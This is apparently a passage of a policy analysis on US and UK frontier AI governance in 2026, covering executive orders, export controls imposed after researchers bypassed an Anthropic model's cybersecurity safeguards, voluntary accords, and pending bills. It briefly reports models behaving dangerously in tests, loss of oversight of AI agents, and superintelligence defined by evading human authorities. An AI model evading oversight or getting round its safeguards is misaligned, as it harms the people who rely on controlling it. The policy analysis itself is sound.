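Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. This allowed Biden to act without a vote in Congress. Republicans and the industry saw this as overreach, according to Axios.

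Trump revoked the order in January 2025 as part of his promise to deregulate AI. This ended required reports that had covered, among other things, whether people could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Seventeen months later, his officials were urgently trying to answer that question about an Anthropic model. The reporting requirement might not have helped them much, since Anthropic was already letting government testers examine its models. But officials and companies still had no agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness was, and regular reports might have given them a reason to develop one.

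### The order of 2 June 2026

In spring 2026 the White House drafted an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, the May draft allowed up to 90 days of access before a company shared a model with other trusted partners, but some industry officials wanted 14 days.

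Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He also said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead (the newsletter binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The decision reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

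The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the maximum review period to 30 days. BGR Group found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. Stigler's theory of regulation would predict a late change that suits companies with access to the president. But the evidence for regulatory capture is only moderate, because the companies did not get the 14 days they wanted and there was a public argument for a short review, which Liu describes as the fear that a longer one would slow American innovation.

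The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to design the testing framework. Under the framework, officials would also help companies choose the trusted partners that receive a model early. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the scheme "voluntary in form" but noted how much it set up, including classified benchmarks run by the NSA.

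Section 3(c) rules out compulsory licensing only in a narrow sense. Under the text in the Federal Register, nothing "in this section" authorises a licence or permit, but section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give to departments. The Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports ten days later.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

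On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Wingrove and Metz (2026) called the order the most significant American intervention so far in an AI company's operations in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

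The department cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a weakness. The company objected that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no one could make safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

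Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also judged that the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge. Officials seem to have worried less about what the researchers had done than about what someone might do next. Only Fable's safeguards kept its users from Mythos's abilities, so a small gap in them could have been the first sign of a larger one.

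On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the filter blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

According to the same post, CAISI had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that another part had considered inadequate.

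The episode does not fit Birkland's account of focusing events very well, because officials acted within days on a private warning about a possible harm rather than on a public disaster. They could act that fast because no other veto player had to agree, but this also meant they did not have to convince anyone outside the executive that the evidence was sound.

### OpenAI's negotiated release

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline, and on 26 June it announced the limited preview that the administration had requested. It released the model generally after further negotiations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the process was "very productive", although the company had objected to such arrangements becoming the norm.

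Axios reports that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved of the release. Lutnick had described his department's role with Fable differently, writing on X that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an order issued four weeks earlier that disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

Both statements make sense as political tactics. Lutnick could claim credit for making a model safe once the problem seemed to be over. The White House avoided responsibility for GPT-5.6, so it could say the decision had been OpenAI's if the model later caused harm. An official who signs a licence can't avoid responsibility so easily, which is one reason for officials to prefer informal requests to a licensing law.

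### A framework for companies that the public could not read

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

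By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework, while the administration had mostly left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small developer might therefore not know whether its next model would qualify for review or what the reviewers would look for.

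CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner found the same on 13 October. The White House seems not to have released it since. Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question was practical because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute in September.

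Officials have a good reason to keep secret the cyberattack tests they use to decide whether a model is a concern. Publishing them would help developers train models for the tests and would show adversaries what American agencies can detect. But the order requires only the benchmarks to be classified, not the framework. The administration could publish the procedure, the time limits and the rights of a company that disputes a finding without revealing the tests.

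### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
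2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An external auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. The companies' own directors have the power to enforce it. A board can dismiss an executive who ignores an auditor, but it must also protect the company's value, and the Accord gives no outsider the right to step in if the board does nothing.

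Existing law might still give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. A company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might face a claim that it had deceived customers. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter in a negligence case, but someone would first have to be harmed and sue.

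On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives and agreed on dates. The Standard carried a Reuters summary of the White House statement, which named SpaceX in place of xAI:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
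- By the same day, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

Deadlines make a promise easier to check, as the Seoul commitments showed in 2024. In January, outsiders will be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor. But a company can meet every deadline without any audit taking place, because the deadlines only cover hiring the auditor. The Reuters summary mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings, and the minimum standards are internal to each company, so a strict developer and a lax one could both comply in full.

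### The president's words and his officials' actions

Executive Order 14409 begins by stating that the United States refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for a broad federal AI law, and in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance mocked foreign AI safety rules. But the administration also took two commercial models off the market, influenced who could use a third, and set deadlines for safety audits.

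One explanation is that the president and his officials object much more to legislation and permanent regulators than to government intervention itself. These actions all left the executive free to decide each case and to reverse its decisions. They also created little that a later president would have to keep or that a court could easily enforce against officials.

Another explanation is that different people made the decisions. Trump postponed the May draft after hearing from technology leaders, while the Commerce Department acted on a warning about security. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under President George W. Bush, favoured a similar view, writing in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the White House had been "all over the place on AI policy". The two explanations could both be true, since an administration without a settled policy would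 want to keep its discretion, and having wide discretion makes it less necessary to settle one.

The FTC investigation fits the first explanation better, because Trump and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to new rules, not to punishing companies. Ferguson warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, but both men said they would strictly enforce existing law.

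### How much choice the companies have

A company can legally decline to take part in the testing framework, but the Fable order shows that the government can halt a release by other means, and developers know this. An export control is especially powerful when it applies to a model used over the internet. It formally restricts only foreigners, but a developer that can't tell which users are foreign has to block everyone.

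Government contracts are a second form of pressure. Anthropic had sought extra limits on military use of its models. After contract talks failed, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and began looking for other providers. Liu points out that, besides revenue, a government contract gives a company a better reputation with state governments and private customers. She thinks federal purchasing can therefore make a voluntary standard very hard for companies to avoid.

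The contract dispute shows other developers that refusing this administration on an important matter can hurt their business. But the dispute was not about pre-release testing, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish a developer for refusing a test. No developer is publicly known to have refused the framework outright. Companies may be afraid to refuse, or they may find the tests useful.

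Cooperation didn't protect Anthropic either. By its own account, it had worked with the American government and the British institute for weeks before the launch, and they had tried to break Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after release. A developer could conclude that it should cooperate more closely, or that cooperation gains it very little. Anthropic chose to cooperate more closely. On the day the controls ended, it promised the government more early access to its models and safeguards, staff to help the testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier work, but the timing makes it hard to see the new promises as entirely voluntary.

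### The case for discretion and the case against it

The administration's main argument for voluntary testing is that it is faster than legislation. Officials can request a model and change the tests within days, while Congress might take years to write a law about capabilities that have since been overtaken. In the Fable case, the order was withdrawn after 18 days. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". On this view, long reviews would help Chinese developers, who do not face them.

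The quick response to Fable may not have improved security much, which weakens it as an example of success. If other available models could already do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do, taking it offline did little to hinder attackers. Meanwhile, organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that an agreed way to rate the severity of such weaknesses might have avoided the controls.

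Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would consider how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much work an attacker would need to do, and how easily someone could discover the method. The criteria are sensible, although it's odd that the companies are writing the standard officials may use to judge them. If officials adopted and published it, other developers would at least know roughly what could get a model withdrawn.

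The government has also applied the argument about China inconsistently, which weakens it. Padilla noted that the bureau that restricted Fable had a permissive policy on exporting advanced chips to China. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues, although none had yet shipped. It is hard to argue that a 30-day test threatens the American lead more than selling a competitor the hardware it needs, even if someone could defend the sales on economic grounds.

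Critics object most to the lack of a published standard. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Padilla called Biden's proposed rules "flawed and overly complex" but thought they were at least predictable. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put more of the blame on the government's lack of expertise, noting that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go to work in government. A published standard would not fix that, because officials would still need the expertise to apply it.

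The evidence of unequal treatment is mixed. The government formally restricted only Anthropic over a capability that its rivals' models apparently shared, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. This looks suspicious, but officials had a specific report about Fable and no equivalent report about the other models. Two weeks later, they also pressed OpenAI to limit its release. The evidence is stronger for smaller developers, who by Stan's account could not read rules that their largest competitors had seen.

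### Bills that would make testing compulsory

The American AI Security Act would replace the government's invitations to AI developers with a legal requirement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

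The NSA would have 30 days and could take another 30. After that, the developer could generally deploy the model only if it followed the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The 60-day maximum is shorter than the 90 days in Trump's abandoned voluntary draft, though the two periods start at slightly different points.

The rule on missed deadlines addresses the industry's fear that a slow agency could block a product indefinitely. But an agency with too few testers might run out of time and let a dangerous model through, so Congress would decide how strict the law was partly through the NSA's budget. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot fill the gap because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

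Other bills and proposals place the power elsewhere, as Crowell & Moring set out:

| Proposal | Who would act | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary and independent auditors | Incident reports, audits and safety assessments; emergency orders to suspend a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Developers must be able to shut systems down; the secretary can order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
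| SAFE AI Act | National Institute of Standards and Technology | A process for testing and verifying models |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Courts | Liability for operators and developers when AI agents hack into systems |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until the agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, which a review before release would miss. The bill would also require the secretary to make a specific finding, which Lutnick's department did not have to do when it restricted Fable. On the published evidence, Fable would have fallen far short of that threshold. A binding law could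 restrain officials as well as companies if it also stopped officials from using export controls to get around it.

### Committees and votes in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they have not agreed on who should write an AI law. One bill, the American AI Security Act, went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule out a special AI panel, which some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had taken no public position on the idea.

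A special panel could combine the bills and negotiate one text. But existing committee chairs would lose influence over an issue that many voters care about, and some know more about parts of it, such as intelligence or trade. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can draft bills and build support for them, but it has no formal power to move a bill towards a vote.

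The parties could also lose the cooperation they already have. The FRONTIER Act began with a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and a Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan. After the election, Trahan was reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without him.

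She would still need Republican votes to pass a law. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so even if they all vote together, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. A president who prefers self-policing can therefore block a bill that has considerable support in his own party, unless supporters attach it to something he wants to sign.

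Legislators were already trying this with chips. In November, House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. Those limits would mostly cost chip makers money, and members can present them as a defence against a rival. We could not infer from a vote for them whether the same members would let the NSA delay the release of an American model.

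## The United Kingdom: a binding law promised and deferred

Labour has governed Britain with a majority in the House of Commons since July 2024. Its 2024 manifesto promised "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). By early December 2026, ministers still had not introduced such a bill. Few others had the power to block one, so ministers must mostly have held back by choice.

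### A draft that never appeared

The government softened its promise within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 2024, where the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". There was talk of a draft bill by the end of that year, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that one main aim was to make companies keep their existing voluntary agreements to submit models for testing before release. The law would have been fairly modest, since it mostly required developers to do what they had already agreed to do.

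In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the delay was a response to JD Vance's and Elon Musk's attacks on European regulation.

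This is weaker evidence of American pressure than in Canada's case, where the government itself said it dropped a tax because of trade talks. The timing fits, because Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. But in January Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan that concentrated on growth and made little mention of safety. A government that had come to see AI mainly as a source of growth might have delayed the bill without prompting from Washington. Jackson cites a Microsoft estimate that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain over £150 billion, although it is hard to see how testing a few frontier models would cause such a delay.

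In December 2025, a LabourList article blamed "competing priorities" for the missing bill. By March 2026, Computer Weekly had found neither a bill nor a consultation, although the government had indicated that frontier AI was among the subjects that needed an act of Parliament.

### Kanishka Narayan and the existing regulators

Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister in September 2025, has given the fullest public account of why no bill has followed. In a debate that December, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked him to commit to an AI bill that would require frontier models to be evaluated before release. Narayan replied that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use" and that the government did not "speculate on legislation", according to extracts from Hansard, the official record, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025).

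Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a recruitment tool, because an employer uses it and equality law already applies if the tool discriminates. The argument is much weaker for a model that breaks into someone's computer system while its developer is still testing it, because no customer is using the model yet. The manifesto pledge was only ever about a handful of companies, so it concerned the exceptions that Narayan's phrase "the vast majority" left room for.

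He defended the same approach on 25 February 2026 in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. Narayan pointed to a 2025 data law's conditions on automated decisions, but said most other regulators checked compliance afterwards. He thought this was an appropriate starting position when combined with the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests.

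Onwurah then asked about an analysis of gaps in AI regulation that an earlier committee had requested in 2023. Narayan had "not seen a single look" that covered AI as a whole, and he couldn't say whether regulators outside his department had done their own reviews. Ministers were therefore relying on existing rules without having checked how well those rules covered the risks. When a peer asked about AI and cyberattacks in the House of Lords the same month, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the department, also listed existing rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

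The department had found one gap in the Online Safety Act, which did not cover some chatbots. After public concern about children and self-harm, the government used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, to seek a power to bring them under the Act. This shows that ministers could legislate on AI quite quickly when they saw an immediate harm, and that they liked to do it by adding a delegated power to another bill.

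Narayan saw less urgency in frontier risk. He told the committee that international discussion had moved away from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards harms people were already experiencing, and he welcomed the change. Asked about giving the institute a basis in statute, he said he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", but promised to keep the matter under review. Britain had still not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention about 18 months after signing it. Narayan saw no significant obstacle but said the work required was extensive.

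On 8 July 2026 Narayan explained another constraint, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Britain could not make the chips it needed, so it had to secure them from abroad, then diversify its suppliers and develop its own strengths in selected areas. He had personally negotiated for 100,000 AI chips. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, noted that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan didn't present this dependence as a reason to avoid regulation, but needing American chips and models gives a minister an obvious reason not to annoy American companies or their government.

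### A new prime minister and a conditional threat

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer later that month. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists Burnham's priorities as the cost of living, regional power and social care. He also promoted Narayan, who now attended Cabinet without being a full member. The change of prime minister is a poor test of whether leadership made the difference, because the party, the manifesto and the responsible minister all stayed the same.

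Narayan's position shifted in August, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had behaved dangerously in tests. He told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports. He also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

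Within weeks, the institute temporarily lost early access to some new American models, which arguably met the minister's condition for legislating, at least briefly. But he had never said what would count as a failure of protection, so nobody could hold him to that condition. Kydland and Prescott's argument about threats applies here, because a company has little reason to fear a law if the minister can keep redefining what triggers it.

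### The claim that superintelligence is already illegal

At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Narayan gave a new reason for not legislating. He said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual type. He therefore wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

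John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers need a licence to train on other people's copyrighted material, and licences for huge datasets are difficult and expensive to obtain. A developer who trains without them generally risks a civil claim from the owners. But this is not a ban on training, because a developer with enough licensed material, or enough of its own, could train lawfully.

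Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest the British courts had come to testing the question. Getty accused Stability of copying its images to train an image generator, but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

The Getty case also suggests a bigger problem with Narayan's argument. Even if British law did prevent anyone from training a frontier model in Britain, British hospitals and banks could still use a model trained in California. Copyright law doesn't ensure that such a model is tested or prevent it from attacking their systems. Narayan's point about infrastructure doesn't describe a legal safeguard, and the government was trying to build more data centres.

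His tone changed again in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He also urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

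### Parliament's demands and the government's replies

Backbenchers had been asking for stronger measures since the spring. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services. The amendment would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and run emergency exercises, and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs from more than one party supported the amendment.

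Burnham's government rejected the idea. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not simply switch off AI, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true, but it doesn't quite answer the proposal, because shutting down a data centre in Britain could still stop an attack running on its computers.

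In September Sobel introduced a separate bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says the bill defines superintelligence by its ability to evade or disable human authorities and so damage national security. It was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills seldom become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance without government support.

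In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill. The government responded on 20 November. Ten days later, Downing Street still named only the cyber bill in its statement on AI policy.

Two days before that response, a Commons committee had published a longer list of demands. Seven of its eleven members, including Byrne, belonged to Labour. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards:

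1. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and use inside the company.
5. No requirement to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory incident reporting.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as models anyone can download.
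9. Inadequate liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

In February, Narayan had been unable to point to a general review like this one. The committee recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a separate regulator to enforce it. Developers had assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers & Law, the evidence showed that companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

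The committee wanted targeted rules, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It did not claim that one act would solve everything, and it accepted that most firms making the most advanced models were based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

### The clause in the cyber bill

The government had by then made one legislative move of its own, tabling an AI clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October, which the House of Lords added. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is intended to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would then make detailed rules under the act, known as secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

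People disagree about how much the clause allows. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a power for the government to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. On this account, ministers can act only after an incident, and companies report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan's October speech had promised work on identifying and reporting near misses, so the clause was weaker than the speech suggested.

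Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, she argues, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. If Smith is right, the clause would partly close the second and third gaps on the committee's list, whereas on Miller's reading it mainly concerns the sixth. In the Commons debate in late November, Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

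The wording Miller quotes favours the narrower reading, but much will depend on the later rules. On either reading, the clause does not address most of the committee's list, including liability and whistleblowers, and the bill covers essential services and their suppliers rather than frontier developers in general.

A delegated power has several advantages for ministers over an AI bill. The cyber bill was already well advanced, so they did not need to find time for a new one. They could also present the clause as protection for hospitals and power stations, which sounds less hostile to American developers than a law regulating AI. Jacobson and colleagues saw American state legislators similarly move a bill into a policy area where it would meet less resistance. Ministers can also wait to decide whom the rules cover and what they require.

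Narayan had defended this flexibility earlier in the bill's passage. He said in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* that covering whole new sectors at once would burden the economy and stifle growth, but that the bill would let the government add sectors later. The speed at which the technology changes is a good argument for this approach. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it, and a minister who never uses the power to add sectors may never have to explain why.

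Peers had already complained about the bill's shift of power to ministers. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that the government proposed 64 amendments to the bill. A UK Parliament amendment paper shows that Lord Clement-Jones challenged a different power in the bill, which would let a minister change part of the act by regulation. He followed a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers. Smith predicted that the AI clause would get only one real day of scrutiny, in late October. MPs debated the bill a month later, but the minister's answer to Onwurah gives little sign that they learned much about the clause.

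### Burnham's evidence and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other Commons committees. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that this remained highly uncertain. He also said that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he admitted he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had.

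Nine months after Narayan welcomed a move away from long-term risks, the prime minister was warning of a "tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. The attack on the department resembles Birkland's focusing events because it was sudden, visible and harmful. The response was partly ready, since the cyber bill only needed to finish its passage, but there was no AI bill to pass.

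Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, for agreement at the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

- Humans can control AI systems, notice when something goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

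The institute would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Cabinet committee that Burnham announced would oversee the government's own work on AI. But the statement from 10 Downing Street contains no domestic AI bill. In it, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help, continuing the voluntary approach.

The statement does promise to pass the cyber bill, which would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and bring in tougher fines. Ministers were ready to bind energy and water companies straight away, but for government services they planned, after the attack on the benefits department, an amendment committing them only to review whether the new rules should apply.

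Twelve days earlier, the Commons committee had asked Burnham to put into British law measures that closely match his second and third guardrails. His government could propose these to a Parliament in which it has a majority. He chose instead to seek them through the G20, which has many more of what Tsebelis calls veto players. G20 leaders normally agree declarations by consensus, so Burnham would need the United States to agree, and Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

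### Reasons to wait, and signs of avoidance

Ministers could not use a British law to control what OpenAI does in California, and Britain is a smaller market than the European Union, so a developer might simply release its models there later. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She treats this as a warning about regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so one cannot explain its 7%, and the EU, which has such a law, was only four percentage points higher. If these figures are a fair guide, a British law would delay some additional releases, but probably not many.

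International rules would reduce the disadvantage of regulating, since no country would be acting alone. Britain can work towards them while also legislating at home, as the Commons committee recommended. A domestic law might give Burnham something concrete to offer other G20 members. Some developers may object less than ministers fear. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

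The charge of avoidance rests mainly on how often the reasons changed. Ministers or their colleagues variously attributed the missing bill to competing priorities, existing regulators, copyright law and the limits of acting alone, while anonymous sources blamed Washington. Each reason has some merit, except perhaps copyright. But because the explanation kept changing while the decision stayed the same, it looks as if the decision came first. Weaver would also recognise passing a difficult choice to somebody else, in this case the G20.

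Burnham's own behaviour fits that theory less well, because a prime minister trying to escape blame would not normally read out his advisers' warning in public and then put himself in charge of the response. He also committed another £500 million in the Budget to AI testing and cyber defences. But The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had taken so long to become concerned.

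Burnham addressed the subject late, but he had been in office for only four months and did not avoid it. The government as a whole is harder to excuse. A short act could have guaranteed the institute access to models sold in Britain and left thresholds and test methods to later regulations, which is reasonable when the technology is uncertain. Kyle had been preparing something close to this in 2024. If the next King's Speech again contains no such bill, ministers will have less excuse than they did then, because they have now told the public that the risk is urgent.

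## Australia: mandatory rules dropped, then adopted

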